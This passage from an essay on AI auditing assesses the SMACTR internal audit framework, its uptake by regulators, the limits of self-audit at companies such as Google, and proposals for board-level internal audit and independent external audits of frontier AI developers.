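Other works cite SMACTR or the medical version without reporting an audit. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes both and suggests that such frameworks could be a blueprint for quality assurance. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, reviewed 66 documents, 17 of them on audits. The audit stages they describe include subgroup tests and a repeat audit, as in the medical version. They found no agreed guidance on the roles within an audit team and no formal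 requirement for how often to audit. Their review shows that the method has spread, but it does not show that the method works, because they did not formally assess the quality of the documents.

Similar steps are even weaker evidence of influence. *AuditMAI* (2024) proposes continuous audits that include scoping, artifact collection and reporting, with the collection ideally automated. Its designers developed it from their experience of past projects. Almost any auditor has to define the scope of the work and gather evidence, so the resemblance does not show that AuditMAI's designers took these steps from SMACTR.

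Among regulators, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has shown the clearest interest. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, the agency's plans for AI medical devices include practices such as medical algorithmic audits. The AI and Digital Healthcare Group says the MHRA has cited the method. Both statements concern the medical version, and neither describes a legal requirement.

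The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit their AI systems regularly. Liu and colleagues cite this recommendation in the paper that introduced their method, so it cannot have been a response to that paper.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received the paper by Raji and colleagues in 2021 as a response to a request for information, but this doesn't show that the agency was interested in it. NIST also publishes a playbook on managing AI risks, which includes a question about what policies an organisation has to keep its use of AI consistent with its stated values and principles. This is close to SMACTR's central question. But the idea could have come from elsewhere, because the references for that part of the playbook include a federal accountability framework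 and a banking regulator's handbook on model risk.

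## Can a company hold itself to account?

Raji and colleagues want an internal audit to do more than teach engineers about ethics. They hope it will make a company answer for its systems. Their case rests on four premises, which they argue for in different parts of the paper:

1. Insiders can see what outsiders cannot, and early enough to prevent harm.
2. A company's own AI principles can serve as the standard.
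3. A fixed and documented procedure makes the findings credible.
4. The company will act on the findings.

### Who controls access

Survey evidence supports the claim that insiders see more. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, none of those who audited their own company's systems reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of outside auditors hired by companies and 50% of those working without a contract. The groups were tiny (11 to 16 people each), but the result fits the study of X's recommender, in which outsiders repeatedly encountered parts that the company had not released.

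However, insiders have this access only while management allows it. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021) describes a dispute that began a few months after the SMACTR paper came out. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's authors, led Google's Ethical AI team. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to study a dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google. She wanted to know whether the technology detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes.

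Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour and what they planned to do with the results. The meetings lasted months before the work could go ahead. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted to be sure that any conclusions were "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

This was a research project on a sister company's data, so it is an imperfect test of access within one firm. Still, the team lost months, and early access is the main advantage Raji and colleagues claim for insiders. Waymo had already released the dataset publicly, so an outside researcher could presumably have started without the meetings.

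Outsiders can be given access too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit systems from other fields, including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Even in AI, the US standards agency NIST tests face recognition models through a special interface, so companies do not have to hand the models over.

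How much access an outsider needs depends on the question. Liu and colleagues thought a hospital could learn most of what it needs by sending new cases to a model and reading its outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to have far more access, including to the model's inner workings, the training process, governance records and staff for interviews. A hospital wants to know whether a tool works on its patients. These auditors would also have to check how a company protects a model from theft and how it uses unreleased systems, which nobody can learn by querying a public product.

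Outsiders can also find problems early. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Insiders still have a narrower advantage, because they can be present when a team chooses its data or decides whether to build the product at all. But they may be slower to notice what everyone around them takes for granted. Brundage and colleagues cite research on close-knit teams whose members keep their doubts to themselves, a risk that SMACTR tries to reduce by putting outside experts on its ethics board.

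### A standard the company writes for itself

Raji and colleagues offered AI principles as a standard only "in the absence of more formalized and universal standards". That is a fair reply to the complaint that principles are vague, since an auditor in 2020 had little else to use, but a weaker one to the complaint that companies choose their own. *Outsider Oversight* argues that internal standards tend to reflect the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that sells software to the police will think first of police officers, although the software also affects the people they stop. Internal auditors may also prefer problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting harder questions, such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked.

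Some developers now share at least a partial standard. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) explains that signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks from its models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds that signatories must decide who will assess whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

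A signatory can therefore no longer set its standard entirely by itself. But these duties concern large-scale risks from general-purpose models, so they would not help Company X audit its smile detector. The signatory also still writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could check. SMACTR leaves the same gap by setting no thresholds.

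Companies can also loosen their frameworks later. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may change its public wording without changing what it does, but an auditor who relied on the new wording would have less to test.

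California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives a self-chosen standard some force, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

### Findings that stay inside the company

Raji and colleagues base the credibility of an audit on procedural justice, the idea that people will accept a result if they think the process was fair and thorough. They are mainly thinking of the product teams, who have to act on the recommendations. Their evidence from tax audits transfers only partly, because an internal auditor cannot fine a company for ignoring it, as a tax authority can.

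Convincing the public is harder. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) say in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, because companies carry them out in different ways and rarely tell outsiders the results. SMACTR could make the audits more consistent if many companies adopted it, but only 7% of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools.

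SMACTR does less about secrecy, because it does not require the company to release any audit documents. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors of all kinds for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Yet 82% agreed in principle that auditors should publish at least some of this material. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients for the lack of disclosure. At Google, Waymo kept the right to decide whether the Ethical AI team could publish its study of pedestrians.

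Secrecy makes audit-washing easier, because a company can announce that it passed an audit without showing what the auditors examined. When ORCAA, an outside firm, audited HireVue, it reviewed the documentation for just one of the company's assessments of job candidates and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Critics said HireVue then misrepresented the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company that used its own staff for an audit would have even more control over what the public learned.

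A company can follow a respected procedure and still leave out an important issue. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across all demographic groups, based on a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against such technology. Even if the figure was right, it did not address how Clearview had obtained its pictures of faces, which was the subject of several legal actions.

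Confidentiality has some benefits, though. Engineers may speak more openly to an auditor if their words will not be published. Companies also worry about lawsuits. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers would rather not know about a problem than have a record of it, and a rule that every finding must be public could make companies even more reluctant to be audited.

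*Outsider Oversight* describes a compromise from finance. The US body that inspects accounting firms does not publish the defects it finds in a firm's quality controls if the firm corrects them within 12 months. Raji, Xu and colleagues propose a register of AI audit summaries, open to the public or to vetted people. A company that used SMACTR could already choose to publish such a summary, but it would be most tempted to after a good result.

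### Whether the company acts

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which makes it hard to stay objective. They also warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and those of the organisation. This might help an auditor who is too trusting, but it does not help one whose manager wants to launch despite a serious fault the auditor has found.

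Their other answer is more convincing. Internal audits have helped to control risk in finance, aviation and the chemical, food and pharmaceutical industries, but Raji and colleagues note that those industries also have regulators, and that audits are only one of several required checks. The AI industry had few such checks in 2020, so the record of other industries is not good evidence that internal audits would work without the other checks.

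The survey suggests that companies often do not commit to acting on audits. Of 43 auditors, 28 had no commitment from the company to address the problems they found within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch. 80% had at some point recommended a change that the company did not make. This last figure is less damning than it looks, because one rejected suggestion in a whole career is enough to count, and some of the suggestions may have been bad. The figures also cover hired and independent auditors, who may have less influence than employees.

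The experiences of two SMACTR authors at Google raise a more personal difficulty. In November 2020, a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Bloomberg reports that Gebru refused, set out conditions, and wrote that if Google could not meet them she would find a suitable last day. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google dismissed her.

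Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had not submitted it for approval in time. The authors replied that they had shown it to others at Google, and several researchers said the company did not enforce the deadline evenly.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had copied confidential documents and private data about other employees out of its systems. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been forwarding emails in which she and Gebru discussed their experiences of discrimination.

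Neither departure followed a SMACTR audit, and neither shows that Google ignored an audit's findings. Google was not always hostile to the team. Dean had helped Gebru get a promotion a few months earlier, and the company followed some of the team's advice. *Outsider Oversight* nevertheless cites the case as an example of a conflict of interest. It says Google dismissed the researchers, but whether Gebru was dismissed is disputed. The case shows that people who examine a company's technology critically can depend on that company for their jobs and for permission to publish. Gebru told Bloomberg that when she could not influence Google from within, she sometimes published a paper, because the outside attention led to changes inside the company. If she is right, her influence inside Google depended partly on being able to publish.

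In 2018, however, Amazon made headlines when it abandoned its hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call this an occasional exception, since the public rarely learns what an internal audit found or whether the company acted on it.

In this case, a company reviewed its own system, found a serious fault and gave the system up. The review was not a SMACTR audit, because Raji and colleagues did not publish the framework until 2020, but it suggests that commercial pressure does not always override the findings of an internal review. It is still a single decision, and outsiders cannot tell how many systems with similar faults have passed other internal reviews.

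### An audit team that answers to the board

Ordinary corporate practice is the best reply to the worry about independence. An internal audit function, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, reports directly to the board. Its head proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. The executives who want to launch a product therefore do not decide whether it is audited, and they cannot keep the findings from the directors. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have such a function, and the profession goes back to the 1930s.

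An internal audit function could also examine more than SMACTR covers. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, since developers release major models about every 110 days and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. An audit of who can approve a launch or override a safety warning stays valid longer and causes less delay. SMACTR covers one product at a time, so one auditor could use it on a product while another checked whether the company had followed earlier recommendations.

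Reporting to the board protects auditors from managers, but not from the interests of the company as a whole, which the directors share. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. A company can bring in outside specialists to work under its own head of audit, which makes the audit somewhat more independent but gives more people access to sensitive information.

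Few leading developers have publicly promised anything like this. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 safety frameworks on internal audit as follows:

| Company | Score | Commitment in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Independent internal audit, though perhaps only of whether staff follow procedure |
| G42 | 25% | Internal audits of compliance with the policy |
| Anthropic | 25% | Independent validation of risk assessments and internal compliance reviews, but no audit function |
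| Google DeepMind | 10% | Governance reviews by an unspecified body |
| xAI | 10% | Regular reviews of its own compliance, not independent |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 0% | None |

The scores measure published commitments about catastrophic risk, not what the companies do. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies and almost certainly have internal auditors, but their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI safety. Amazon scored zero on internal audit, yet it had once abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review, so a low score does not mean a company will ignore its own findings. OpenAI also scored zero, but it scored 90% for board oversight because a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them. Without internal auditors, though, such a committee has to rely largely on what management tells it, unless it commissions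 its own investigation.

### Auditors from outside

Two papers Raji co-wrote in 2022 put much more weight on outsiders. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that the law require independent audits against clear standards, and that companies be required to disclose the main results. *Outsider Oversight* criticises policymakers for relying on audits that companies control.

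These papers extend the 2020 view more than they reverse it. Raji, Xu and colleagues say they want to show why nobody should rely on internal audits alone, not to belittle them, and the SMACTR paper had already said that internal audits complement external ones. In 2020, the SMACTR paper gave outsiders' lack of access as a reason to audit from within, but by 2022 Raji, Xu and colleagues considered it the most serious weakness of AI auditing and wanted vetted outsiders to have controlled access.

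Working outside a company does not by itself make an auditor independent. *Outsider Oversight* cites a two-year randomised trial in India, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited factories did. Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor and controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access. Outsiders can also miss problems. NIST tested face recognition software for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after *Gender Shades*.

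Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside audits of the leading AI developers. They argue that a company racing to release a model is badly placed to judge whether the model is too risky, and that its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve the model early. Independent auditors would check the company's claims and assess the whole organisation, including systems it uses only internally. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between audit work and the industry. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

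Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still take much of the company's information on trust. At the next level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine their proposal carefully, but it does not refute their point about conflicts of interest.

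Brundage and colleagues, too, describe outside audits as a complement to a company's own safety work. At the levels of auditing feasible now, outside auditors would depend heavily on insiders' records, including records of what the company knew before launch and why it went ahead. A SMACTR audit would supply many of those records, if the company agreed to hand them over.
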